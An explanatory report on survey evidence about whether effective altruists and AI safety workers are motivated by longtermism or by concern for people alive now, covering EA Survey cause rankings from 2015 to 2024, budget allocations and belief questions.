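# Survey evidence on longtermist motivation among effective altruists and AI safety workers

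## What the surveys are asked to settle

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and community that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good. Its members compare cause areas, which are broad problems such as global health, animal welfare or the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and direct money and careers towards the ones where they expect to achieve the most. Many people who work on AI risk belong to this community or have passed through it. They used to explain their work mainly by its effect on the far future, arguing that an AI catastrophe would wipe out every later generation as well as the present one. Many now explain the same work by the danger to people alive today. Researchers have tracked the community's priorities since 2015, chiefly through the recurring EA Survey, and have more recently surveyed AI safety workers directly. The results bear on a dispute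 over whether these people changed their motives, different people replaced them, or only the public explanation changed.

### Longtermism and its alternatives

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a catastrophe from which humanity ever recovers is not existential, even if recovery takes many millennia. They use "global catastrophe" for any event that kills at least 5 billion people. Such an event is more than half as bad as extinction to someone who counts only the living, but extinction may be thousands of times worse to someone who counts all future people.

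Longtermism is the view that effects on the very long-term future are a main consideration in deciding what to do, or in strong versions the most important one. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends two strong claims. The axiological claim, about value, is that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The deontic claim, about duty, is that far-future effects are the most important factor in what a person ought to do. The "far future" here starts at a surprisingly distant date, such as 100 years after the decision. Both claims are comparative, and Greaves and MacAskill do not deny that helping people now can do great good.

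The term "longtermism" also covers positions weaker than strong longtermism. In Greaves and MacAskill's usage, longtermism is only the view that we should be particularly concerned that the far future goes well. *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, an essay from within the movement, proposes giving the long term and the short term roughly similar value. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) distinguish a minimal view, which concerns a few risks and a few choices, from an expansive view, in which far-future effects settle nearly every choice. *Introduction to longtermism* describes a family of views. This range makes survey answers hard to interpret, because a respondent who agrees that future people matter may hold any of these positions, and may still have taken a job in AI safety for some other reason.

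People who use present-generation reasoning justify work on a risk by the harm it could do to people alive now. Some of them hold a "person-affecting" view, which says that making people happy is good but making additional happy people has little or no value. Others accept that future people matter but doubt that anyone can predictably help them. A survey question about the moral worth of future generations would separate these two groups, although both reject the longtermist case for the work.

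Survey reports add to the confusion when they sort causes into "longtermist" and "near-termist". These labels mark groups of causes whose ratings are correlated. AI risk is in the longtermist group whatever a respondent's reason for supporting it.

### From future generations to people alive now

By 2022 some writers in the movement were making a case for reducing existential risk that did not depend on future generations, as in *Long termism vs existential risk*. Organisations changed their vocabulary too. *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* listed several that had moved from "longtermism" to "global catastrophic risks". The funder Open Philanthropy renamed a longtermist community-building team, and the Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, made a similar change. It explained in a reply under *Mildly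 against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* that the new phrase covered both donors moved by future generations and donors who saw preventing catastrophe in the next few decades as the best way to help people alive today.

Some campaigners have since gone further and dropped extinction as their lead message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of existential risk has failed to mobilise the public, and recommends campaigning on nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Not all critics have followed this change of vocabulary. A position paper from AlgorithmWatch, which scrutinises automated decision-making, still introduces longtermism when describing how people talk about advanced AI.

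### Why the job does not reveal the motive

Suppose a project lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a million, from 2% to 1.9999%. About 8 billion people are alive, so the project prevents 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths in expectation. The phrase "in expectation" matters, because the project will almost certainly make no difference, and the 8,000 is an average over a tiny chance of saving everyone. A commenter worked this sum in a discussion that Sanjay (2023), in *How many people are neartermist and have high P(doom)?*, opened by asking who feared AI without being a longtermist. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

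Counting future people greatly increases the expected number of lives saved. In Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, humanity stays on Earth for a million years at 10 billion lives a century, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. The same one-in-a-million cut then saves 100 million lives in expectation, 12,500 times the figure for the present generation. On their main estimate of 10<sup>24</sup> lives, it saves 10<sup>18</sup>. But saving the 8,000 lives expected in the present generation would already be a fine result for most careers, so someone who counts only present people can choose the same job as someone who also counts future people.

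Whether they will choose it depends on what else the money or the career could do. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with antimalarial bednets at around $4,000. If the one-in-a-million cut costs $1 billion, it saves present lives at $125,000 each, about thirty times the cost with bednets. Including the 10<sup>14</sup> future lives lowers the cost to $10 per life. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) modelled almost the same case, a billion dollars a year for a cut of about one in a million, but counted only the years of life that people then alive would lose. He estimated a mean cost of about $9,200 per year of life. That compares well with extra health spending in rich countries but poorly with the best global health charities, so Lewis called existential risk reduction a good buy for people with a person-affecting view, though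 probably not the best one.

His inputs were cautious, including a 1% chance of extinction from all causes over the century. A commenter on his post assumed a 1-in-10 chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years, and that $1 billion of safety research would remove a hundredth of that risk. The research would then lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points and save an expected 8 million people alive today, at $125 a life. The commenter thought these figures were probably a little optimistic, but still preferred AI work to poverty reduction, even counting only the benefits to people alive today.

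The two ethical views recommend the same job when the risk looks high and easy to reduce, but different jobs when it looks low. Two people in Sanjay's discussion illustrate this. One put the chance of extinction from AI at between 1% and 5% over 30 years, rejected longtermism, and judged that other work would do more good, partly because they doubted that technical safety research lowers the risk at all. The other put the chance at 2%, took longtermism seriously, and thought 2% was high enough to justify the work. If both had put the chance at 20%, an observer might have been unable to infer anything about their ethics from their jobs.

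Shulman and Thornley apply the present-generation case to government policy. They combine published estimates of the risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe over the next 100 years. For an American alive today, that means about a 1% chance of dying in one within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They argue that these figures justify governments doing much more to reduce these risks "even if future generations do not matter at all". More than half of the 17% comes from a single estimate for AI, so the argument is weaker if that estimate is too high, though the other two risks remain.

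Beliefs about risk can also change beliefs about ethics. Longtermism requires that people be able to affect the far future, and another commenter in Sanjay's discussion observed that a large extinction risk from a single source in the near future might be easier to reduce than many small ones. A person who comes to fear AI therefore gains a reason to accept longtermism. If survey respondents who worry about AI are more often longtermists, their worry may have come before their longtermism.

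### Four explanations

People may have stopped giving future generations overriding moral weight, perhaps because they found the arguments less convincing over time or because the movement's critics persuaded them.

They may instead have kept their ethics and changed the public explanation. Salon (2022) published a critic's argument that the definition of longtermism was itself a marketing question, since many people would find the underlying ideas objectionable. Such a change can be made openly. Shulman and Thornley argue publicly that longtermists should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to pursue catastrophe policy in politics. They say this would lower existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy, and that voters could accept it. A longtermist who takes that advice gives the public a sound reason, though not her main one.

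A change in membership could produce the same shift in public talk even if no one changed their mind or message, which is called a composition effect. The average view would move if newcomers worried about AI for their own sake and their families', and some of the earlier longtermists left.

The motives may also have been mixed from the start. According to *Ethics of existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) bases concern about existential risk on the future, the present, what humanity owes its past, the virtues of a civilisation and humanity's possible cosmic significance. Ordinary statements of motive are also hard to classify. A commenter under *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This* wanted above all to live, and wanted everyone's children and grandchildren to live too, which includes some people not yet born but has little to do with the next million years.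 If many workers always had several reasons, a higher estimate of the risk could lead them to emphasise the present generation more without any change in their ethics.

Each account predicts a different pattern of answers to the same question about longtermism over several years.

| Explanation | Average in the group | Same people over time | Anonymous answers and public statements |
|---|---|---|---|
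| Changed ethics | Belief falls, among long-standing members too | Many agree less than they did | Both move |
| Changed public explanation | Belief holds steady | Most hold steady | Only public statements move |
| Changed membership | Belief falls, but holds steady within each joining year | Those who stay hold steady | Both move, because different people are speaking |
| Mixed from the start | Both kinds of reason appear in the earliest answers | Ethics hold steady; the reason people put first may change | Private answers contain both reasons before public ones do |

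The accounts can all be partly true. Mixed motives in particular make it easy to change explanations, because a speaker with two sincere reasons can give whichever one suits the audience.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the available surveys are repeated cross-sections, which draw a new sample each time, so researchers can use them to measure change in the group but not in individuals. In a hypothetical community of 100 people, 60 are longtermists. If 50 people join and 10 of them are longtermists, the share falls from 60% to 47% although nobody has changed their mind. The share would also fall to 47% if nobody joined and 13 of the original members gave up longtermism. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by comparing people who joined in the same year across surveys, but a cohort's average also changes when its longtermists leave or stop answering. A stable average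 doesn't show that individuals kept their views either, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

A panel, in which researchers question the same people again, separates these cases because it can show that a particular respondent agreed with longtermism in one year and disagreed in a later one. But a panel recruited in 2020 includes nobody who joined in 2023, so it can't show how much of the group's shift comes from individuals changing their minds. People who lose interest in the movement may also ignore the second questionnaire, and their views are the most likely to have changed. Researchers also have to ask about ethical views, because a respondent who ranks AI higher among causes than before may have changed only their estimate of the risk.

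Anonymous answers are most useful for testing the suspicion that people say one thing in private and another in public. Anonymous respondents have less reason to please an employer, a funder or a journalist, so a gap between their answers and the same group's public statements would be evidence that people had changed their explanation for the public. These answers are still only stated motives, and people can be wrong about what motivates them.

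Signed statements are the weakest evidence of motive. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For *Why They're Worried*, a student paper that was not peer reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories and heard back from 37, including 21 they spoke with personally. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. Their worries included misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power, and many had signed to get the attention of regulators, developers or the public. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small and self-selected,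 so its proportions are a poor guide to the other signatories, but it is enough to show that people did not all sign for the same reason.

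## Cause rankings in the EA Survey, 2015 to 2024

The EA Survey is the longest record of what effective altruists want their movement to work on. Respondents rate causes without having to justify their ratings, so the answers show that AI risk gained support and roughly when, but not why.

### How the survey works

Rethink Charity ran the first EA Survey in 2014, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs it now, according to *Effective Altruism Survey*, a reference page on the movement's discussion forum. The survey is nominally annual, but there was none in 2016, and the only full editions since 2020 were in 2022 and 2024. No 2025 or 2026 edition appears to have opened. The latest ratings come from a questionnaire that went online in December 2024, so they predate nearly two years of developments in AI.

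Anyone who identifies with effective altruism, however loosely, can take the EA Survey. Rethink Priorities posts a public link and asks readers to share it, and in 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the community, offered one randomly chosen respondent $1,000 to give to charity. The survey can't draw a random sample because nobody has a list of all effective altruists. Highly engaged people are more likely to answer than less engaged people, so the averages lean towards their views.

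The main question asks how much effective altruists should prioritise each cause. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*, give the five possible answers:

1. The cause should get no resources.
2. It is not a priority but should get some resources.
3. It deserves significant resources, though less than the top priorities.
4. It should be a near-top priority.
5. It should be the top priority.

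Respondents can give the top rating to as many causes as they like. In 2019, 1,687 people gave it to at least one cause, and 278 of them gave it to several.

About 3,000 people rated the causes in 2022 and about 1,850 in 2024. This drop in respondents of more than a third could by itself shift the average ratings if the people who stopped answering had different priorities from those who continued.

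Comparable ratings start in 2015 because the 2014 survey offered only two possible answers for each cause. The list of causes has also changed since then. Until 2018, a single item covered the far future apart from AI. The researchers then added separate items for biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons), nuclear security and other existential risks, as well as an item for mental health. The 2015 survey therefore has no separate rating for biosecurity.

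### From global poverty to AI

| Survey | Causes with the highest average ratings |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Global poverty, far ahead of the rest |
| 2019 | Global poverty, then cause prioritisation, AI risk, climate change and biosecurity |
| 2020 | Global poverty, then cause prioritisation and AI risk, about level |
| 2022 | Global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity, roughly level |
| 2024 | AI risk and global health and poverty, level, followed by biosecurity and animal welfare |

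"Cause prioritisation" here means research into which causes deserve the money.

Global poverty still had a clear lead in 2019, when 62% of respondents called it a top or near-top priority. Most other causes got between 34% and 49%. Counting only "top priority" answers, Rethink Charity found climate change in second place, slightly ahead of AI risk, which had been second the year before. AI risk had the higher average rating. More respondents called climate change a top priority than its average rating suggested, and Elsey and Moss saw the same pattern in 2022.

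By 2022, there was no longer a clear leader among global poverty, AI risk and biosecurity. Elsey and Moss compared causes in pairs, scoring each respondent 1 if they rated the first cause higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if they rated it lower. They then averaged the scores across respondents, so a result of 0.5 means that neither cause is ahead. Every pairing of those three causes scored close to 0.5. Biosecurity scored about 0.67 against climate change, which means that respondents favoured biosecurity by roughly two to one, with ties split evenly. Among highly engaged respondents, AI risk already had the highest average rating of any cause.

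In 2024, 35% of respondents called AI risk the top priority, and 30% chose global health and poverty. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% put each cause at or near the top. Their average ratings were level, just below 4 on the five-point scale.

Animal welfare's ratings have risen ever since the first ratings were collected, and in 2024 it joined the highest-rated causes for the first time. Its support is more divided than biosecurity's. About 21% of respondents called animal welfare the top priority, compared with 15% for biosecurity, but biosecurity had the higher average rating because another 47% put it near the top. Climate change and mental health were rated lower in 2024 than in any earlier year.

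Biosecurity's rating fell between 2022 and 2024, while AI risk and animal welfare were the only causes to gain. If effective altruists had simply come to care more about future generations, support for preventing engineered pandemics and nuclear war should have risen along with support for AI safety, since either could also cut off the future. A better explanation is something specific to AI, such as a belief that the danger had grown or come closer. That belief could increase support among longtermists as easily as among people concerned only with those alive today, so the ratings don't show which group accounts for the gain.

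The published accounts conflict on whether nuclear security rose or fell between the 2020 and 2022 surveys. Elsey and Moss describe a large rise for both nuclear security and biosecurity, and suggest the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as possible explanations. Ballan says most causes peaked around 2020 and lists nuclear security among those that declined afterwards.

The earlier account is more likely to be correct, so ratings of nuclear security probably rose until 2022 and had fallen by 2024. When a reader asked Moss whether the changing mix of respondents might explain the trends, he checked the results split by engagement and said that support for nuclear security, biosecurity and AI had risen among both more and less engaged respondents. The timing of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine also fits this account. It began in February 2022, after the 2020 survey and before the next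 one, so it could have raised concern about nuclear weapons in 2022 but could not have caused a peak in 2020.

### How the labels "longtermist" and "near-termist" arose

Researchers at Rethink Priorities noticed that people who rated one existential risk highly tended to rate the others highly too. They examined this with factor analysis, which uses the correlations between all the ratings to identify a small number of hidden influences, called "factors", that could have produced them. A cause's "loading" on a factor measures how closely its ratings follow that factor. When a single factor explains the correlation between two causes' ratings, the correlation equals the product of their loadings. If AI risk had a loading of 0.7 and biosecurity 0.6, for example, their ratings would have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

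Factor analysis groups causes but does not name the groups, so researchers have to decide what the causes in each group have in common. In the 2020 data they found three factors, which they called longtermist, near-termist and "meta", the last covering work such as building the movement. The 2020 list included an item called "broad longtermism", for work on the far future other than preventing existential risks. Although this item came closest to naming the philosophy, it loaded only very weakly on the longtermist factor and was one of its worst indicators.

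For the 2022 survey, Elsey and Moss classed AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear risk, other existential risks and other longtermist work as longtermist, and global poverty, mental health and other near-termist work as near-termist. They put animal welfare, cause prioritisation, movement building and climate change under "other". Ratings of climate change correlate with those of the near-termist causes, but Elsey and Moss kept it out of that group because some people might support work on it for the sake of the far future.

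An earlier result supports their caution. In 2019 Rethink Charity also made respondents choose a single broad cause, and the long-term future was the most common choice, at 40.8%. It was also the most common choice among people who had given climate change their top rating, at 46%. The figure was 85% for supporters of AI risk but only 55% for supporters of biosecurity. Even the 85% is hard to interpret, because the option's full name was "Long Term Future/Catastrophic and Existential Risk Reduction", and a person who feared dying in an AI catastrophe had no other obvious option to choose.

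### The split in 2022

Elsey and Moss used these groups to count how many respondents favoured each side. They took each respondent's highest rating for any cause, even if it was only a 4, and noted which causes had received it.

| Causes given the respondent's highest rating | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Longtermist but not near-termist | 37.6% |
| Near-termist but not longtermist | 21% |
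| Both | 26% |
| Neither, for example animal welfare alone | 16% |

Among respondents who favoured only one side, almost twice as many favoured longtermist causes as near-termist ones. But a quarter of respondents gave their highest rating to causes from both groups, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two opposed camps. The count also slightly favours the longtermist side, because it includes five longtermist causes and only three near-termist ones.

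More engaged respondents were more likely to favour longtermist causes. Elsey and Moss classed the top two of the five engagement levels as high engagement, a group that made up about 55% of the sample. In this group, 47% favoured only longtermist causes and 13% only near-termist ones. Among less engaged respondents, the corresponding figures were 26% and 31%.

The overall result therefore depends heavily on who responds. If highly engaged people had made up 30% of the sample instead of 55%, and each group's answers had stayed the same, the longtermist share would have been about 32% and the near-termist share about 26%. The two shares could have been nearly equal in a survey that reached more of the movement's less engaged members.

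Less engaged and highly engaged respondents differ most visibly on climate change. In 2022, less engaged respondents rated it above most other causes, while highly engaged respondents placed it near the bottom. The same contrast appeared in 2024, when highly engaged respondents gave higher ratings to AI risk, animal welfare and movement building. That year, engagement predicted priorities better than age, gender or any other characteristic the researchers tested. Men and younger people also favoured longtermist causes somewhat more in 2022.

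These characteristics only weakly predict which causes a person supports. In the 2019 data, members of LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, had 2.5 times the odds of giving AI risk the top rating. Yet Rethink Charity's models for individual causes, which included forum membership and many other traits, explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in ratings.

One reader of the 2022 results suspected that the engagement gap came partly from how engagement was defined. People who work for the movement's organisations are likely to call themselves highly engaged, while committed donors who work elsewhere and give much of their salary to global health may not. Moss agreed that engagement is different from commitment or impact, but said the pattern also held for other indicators of involvement, including the Giving What We Can pledge. He found this surprising. It counts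 against the reader's explanation, because pledgers are the sort of committed donors the definition would supposedly miss.

Another reader pointed out that most funding for building the community has gone to longtermist projects, so it would be unsurprising if the community had filled up with people who support them. Moss accepted that dividing the survey results by the funding ratio would put global health ahead almost everywhere, but he doubted that influence rises in proportion to spending. He guessed that much of the pull towards longtermist causes came from the support of the movement's most prominent people, partly independently of their budgets. Nobody in the exchange had data that could separate the effect of funding from that of prominent supporters.

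### A cause is not a justification

A commenter objected to the labels, arguing that longtermism is a reason for working on some causes rather than others, and that most causes can be supported for more than one reason. Someone who cares only about people alive today can worry about nuclear war because of the record of near misses. The same concern can motivate work on AI risk, since many people in that field expect dangerous systems soon. A longtermist can work on poverty because economic growth in poor countries compounds over generations. A person who campaigns for animals may fear that humanity will make its present treatment of them permanent. The commenter worried that readers would take "longtermist" as a description of people's beliefs, and that repeating the word would reinforce a division the evidence did not establish.

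Moss replied that he and Elsey had already said people might support these causes for reasons other than longtermism. He defended the grouping, arguing that the causes do have something in common and that readers would learn less if each were treated separately. He added that the terms were familiar and that the obvious substitute, "existential risk", would leave out some of the work in the group.

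He used a correlation to argue that people's ratings do reflect their stated beliefs. The researchers had subtracted each respondent's average rating of near-termist causes from their average rating of longtermist ones. This difference had a correlation of 0.457 with agreement that effects on the very long-term future matter most. That is strong for a survey of attitudes, because single questions measure beliefs imprecisely. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.21, so agreement with the statement accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the difference. The label therefore reflects a real tendency but is a poor guide to what any one respondent believes.

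Support for some longtermist causes is a weaker sign of longtermism than support for others. In both 2022 and 2024, people who accepted longtermism and related ideas tended to rate AI risk higher, but they rated biosecurity and nuclear security about the same as everyone else did. People therefore support these two causes, which are among the main ones in the longtermist group, almost regardless of whether they are longtermists.

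The commenter welcomed the survey but still wanted different terms, and mentioned several that other writers had proposed, such as "bed-nets" and "light-cone" (the region of the universe that humanity could ever reach). In a larger concession, Moss said he thought supporters of the two groups differed more in how they judge evidence and uncertainty than in how they regard the near or distant future. Willingness to back projects with a low probability of success and a very large payoff predicted which causes people supported about as well as belief in longtermism did. He said the names would ideally not imply any explanation, because people's reasons differ.

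If Moss is right, many people avoid AI safety work because they distrust speculative projects, and many who choose it are comfortable with a low chance of success. Neither attitude depends on how much moral weight a person gives future generations.

### Dividing a budget

Ratings don't force respondents to choose between causes, so someone can call four causes the top priority. Rethink Priorities therefore began asking people to divide the movement's resources among causes by percentage.

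The first such question appeared in a supplementary survey between December 2023 and January 2024, which about 600 people answered. Rethink Priorities' *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment* described it as significantly shorter than the main survey. Elsey and Moss report these average allocations:

| Cause | Average share |
|---|---|
| Global health and development | 29.7% |
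| AI risk | 23.2% |
| Farmed animal welfare | 18.7% |
| Other existential risks | 16.0% |
| Wild animal welfare | 5.1% |
| Other causes | 7.3% |

Global health comes first, but the order depends on how finely the question divides the causes. AI and the other existential risks total 39.2%, well ahead of global health. The two kinds of animal welfare total 23.8%, about the same as AI. Highly engaged respondents gave more to AI and farmed animals and less to global health, but ranked the causes in the same order. Compared with an estimate of how the movement divided its resources in 2019, respondents wanted less for global health and more for AI and animals. The movement's leaders, polled in the same year as that estimate, wanted an even larger share for AI and existential risk.

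Most respondents to the supplement also said that the movement's philosophical ideas and principles had influenced their decision to join more than its particular causes had. While 57.2% said they would at least probably have joined a movement that largely ignored the causes they then cared about most, 31.5% thought they would more likely have stayed away. The cause came first for this last group, so someone who joined because they already feared AI may have learned the longtermist argument later, as an additional reason to do what they already wanted to do.

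The full 2024 survey used broader categories. On average, respondents gave 35.0% of resources to longtermist causes, 36.6% to near-term causes focused on humans, 24.3% to near-term causes focused on animals and 10.0% to anything else. These figures add up to 105.9%. Each average includes only the people who answered for that category, so the four averages come from slightly different sets of people. Blank answers can inflate an average. If half of the respondents give 20% to "other" and the rest leave it blank to mean zero, the published average is 20%, although the average for the whole group is 10%.

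Scaling the four figures down to total 100% gives about 33%, 35%, 23% and 9%, assuming that blanks inflated every category by the same proportion. Blanks may instead have inflated "other" most, since it is the easiest box to skip, in which case the first three published figures are nearly right. Either way, the longtermist and near-term human shares are within two percentage points of each other.

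There was again a large difference by engagement. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term human ones, while less engaged respondents would give 29.7% and 45.8%.

That category's full name was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)". People who rated AI risk highly gave it almost twice as much as others did, and gave less to the near-term categories. But the category covered catastrophic risks whatever a respondent's reasons for caring about them, so it would have suited someone who feared an AI catastrophe within ten years as well as someone thinking of the next million years. The result therefore doesn't show that supporters of AI safety think of their cause as longtermist.

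The longtermism figures for 2022 (37.6%) and 2024 (35.0%) measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence of a decline. The 2022 figure is the share of respondents who gave their highest ratings to longtermist causes and not to near-termist ones. The 2024 figure is the share of a budget that respondents allocated to longtermist causes. A respondent who gave both AI risk and global poverty a 5 was not counted in the 37.6% in 2022, but in 2024 would have had to decide how much money each should get. Animal welfare belonged to neither group in 2022, but in 2024 it had its own category and received about a quarter of the budget.

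For 2024, Rethink Priorities also did not recalculate the other summary measure from 2022, the difference between average ratings of longtermist and near-termist causes, and it warned against treating the new categories as replacements. The supplement does not provide an equivalent measure, because its respondents divided money among specific causes and had no obvious place for climate change except "other". Researchers can still compare ratings of individual causes and agreement with a statement of longtermism, because the 2022 and 2024 surveys asked about both on the same scales.

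## Direct questions about belief in longtermism

In 2022, Rethink Priorities began asking EA Survey respondents about longtermism itself. Respondents rate their agreement, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", that "the most important consideration" in doing good is how our actions affect the very long-term future. Their answers are better evidence of motive than cause ratings are, but they don't show why anyone took a particular job.

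### A divided answer in 2022

Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that 46% of respondents agreed with the statement in 2022 and 37% disagreed. The answers had two peaks, at "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree".

The statement is close to Greaves and MacAskill's claim that far-future effects are the most important factor in what a person ought to do. Someone who gives the long term and the short term equal weight should reject the statement. Moss has called the wording rather strong and pointed out that people can be clearly longtermist without endorsing it. The 46% figure therefore probably underestimates how many respondents held some form of longtermism.

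People can also disagree because they doubt that anyone can predictably help future generations. Moss mentioned unpublished research on the general public in which doubts about influencing the far future mattered more than a lack of concern for future generations. If effective altruists are similar, many of the 37% disagreed because of such doubts.

Rethink Priorities asked about several related ideas in the same survey:

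| Idea | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| I am comfortable supporting work with a low probability of success and a high impact | 66% | 19% |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most | 46% | 37% |
| I endorse being roughly risk-neutral, even if I become more likely to achieve nothing | 37% | 41% |
| Most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital or other non-biological minds | 27% | 43% |

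A risk-neutral person judges a gamble only by its average result, so they value a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives as much as saving 1,000 for certain. The usual calculation in favour of longtermism relies on this attitude, because it multiplies a tiny change in risk by an enormous number of future lives. But 46% of respondents agreed that the far future matters most, while 37% accepted risk neutrality, so at least 9% accepted longtermism without accepting risk neutrality.

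Highly engaged respondents and men were more likely to agree with the longtermism statement, and older respondents were less likely to. These patterns remained when Elsey and Moss controlled for several other characteristics at once.

### A small fall by 2024

Average agreement was about 0.1 points lower in 2024 on the five-point scale, and the answers again had two peaks. A drop this small would result if one respondent in ten moved down a single step, such as from "somewhat agree" to the middle answer, or if one in forty moved down four steps, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

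Chance could account for much of the fall. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, which is plausible for a divisive question, and that as many people answered it as rated the causes, about 3,000 in 2022 and 1,850 in 2024. The averages of two random samples of those sizes would often differ by up to 0.08 points even if opinion had not changed. The reported fall is only slightly larger, and it is rounded. EA Survey respondents are volunteers, so a change in who chose to answer could also have lowered the average.

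Agreement with the statement about digital minds rose by about 0.1 over the same period. People who agree with that statement also tend to accept longtermism, so a general decline in support for longtermist ideas should have lowered agreement with both.

AI risk's average rating rose between the two surveys while agreement with longtermism fell slightly, so the spread of longtermism is a poor explanation for the rise. Longtermists rate AI risk higher than other respondents in each survey, but that doesn't explain why the average changed. A growing fear of AI itself fits the figures better. Rethink Priorities ran the 2022 survey in November and December, just as OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many respondents would have had reason to revise their estimates of the danger before the next survey.

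The near-stability is also evidence against the idea that effective altruists abandoned longtermism in large numbers after 2022. It doesn't show whether support changed earlier, because there is no figure from before Rethink Priorities first asked the question. By then, some writers in the movement were already arguing for AI safety without mentioning future generations.

### What agreement predicts

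Agreement with the statement has a correlation of 0.457 with a preference for longtermist causes. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 65% of people with above-average agreement would also have an above-average preference for longtermist causes, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated. The 65% comes from the formula ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. It is approximate because the answers on longtermism have two peaks.

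People who agree more with longtermism tend to give lower ratings to global poverty and climate change. Among the longtermist causes, agreement is mainly associated with higher ratings of AI risk, possibly because pandemics and nuclear weapons have already killed people and are frightening without any theory about the far future. The case for worrying about AI depended more on argument, at least in 2022, and may have appealed most to people already willing to follow abstract arguments to unusual conclusions.

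People who endorse longtermism also tend to be more comfortable with low-probability, high-impact work, and that comfort predicted cause preferences about as well as longtermism did. Correlations between pairs of the four ideas in the table ranged from 0.21 to 0.47, so part of longtermism's apparent influence may come from comfort with work that is unlikely to succeed.

A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. If each attitude has the same correlation *r* with cause preference, and the two attitudes have a correlation *s* with each other, together they explain 2*r*²/(1 + *s*) of the variation in preferences. With *r* at 0.457 and *s* between 0.21 and 0.47, that is between 28% and 35%. Comfort with long shots explains 21% by itself, so also knowing whether someone is a longtermist adds only 8 to 14 percentage points.

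Since 66% of respondents were comfortable with long shots and only 46% accepted the longtermism statement, at least a fifth were comfortable with long shots but did not accept the statement. They could find AI safety work attractive despite its uncertain results without thinking that the far future matters most.

### Supporting AI work without agreeing

The published percentages give a rough minimum for how many people support AI work without agreeing with the statement. In 2024, about 70% of respondents put AI risk at or near the top of their priorities. If 46% still agreed with the statement, and all of them also prioritized AI risk, then the other 24% of respondents, about a third of those who prioritized AI risk, did so without agreeing. The actual proportion is likely to be higher, because some longtermists will have given AI a low rating. The small fall in average agreement also suggests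 that slightly fewer than 46% agreed.

This minimum includes people who chose the middle answer. The minimum for people who disagreed outright is much lower. If 37% disagreed, as in 2022, and they included all of the 30% who gave AI a lower rating, the remaining 7% disagreed with longtermism and still put AI at or near the top. Only 35% called AI the top priority, so all of them could have been longtermists, and the minimum for that group is zero.

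Supporters who don't agree with the statement may be thinking of people alive now, hold a weaker form of longtermism, or have no settled view. A reader of the 2024 results raised the first possibility, asking whether and why AI risk counted as a longtermist cause when many effective altruists expect serious danger within ten years and could justify the work without considering anyone born a century from now.

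Rethink Priorities replied that it had not classified any cause as longtermist in its 2024 report. It agreed that the underlying question was reasonable, and reasoned that if respondents who prioritized AI now saw it as a near-term problem, they might allocate more of the movement's resources to near-term categories. These respondents allocated less to those categories than others did, and more to the longtermist category. Rethink Priorities added that people who agreed with the longtermism statement tended to give AI a higher priority.

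The budget figures can't show whether longtermism motivates support for AI safety work, because the longtermist category also covered global catastrophic risks. The answers on longtermism are more useful. They show that longtermists are more common among supporters of AI safety work than among other respondents, but a third or more of those supporters may still not accept the statement. A researcher could investigate their motives by asking whether they would back the same work if it benefited only people alive today.

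### AE Studio's survey of active effective altruists

A 2024 survey gave a less favourable picture of longtermism's standing in the movement. The survey came from AE Studio, a company that also researches AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 250 effective altruists responded after seeing posts on LessWrong and the movement's own forum. AE Studio promised to donate $40 to charity for each respondent who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. It surveyed technical alignment researchers separately and designed this questionnaire for people outside that field.

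Respondents gave their own opinion of each statement and later predicted what the community as a whole would say.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Predicted to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus | About 25% | About 45% | Over 40% |
| The movement's shift towards longtermism was positive | 25–30% | About 35% | Over 40% |

The figure for the shift is a range because AE Studio's post gives about 25% agreement for both statements, while its later comments give about 30% for the shift. On either figure, more people disagreed than agreed. The company released the anonymised answers and its analysis code in *alignment survey dashboard*, so anyone can recalculate the percentages.

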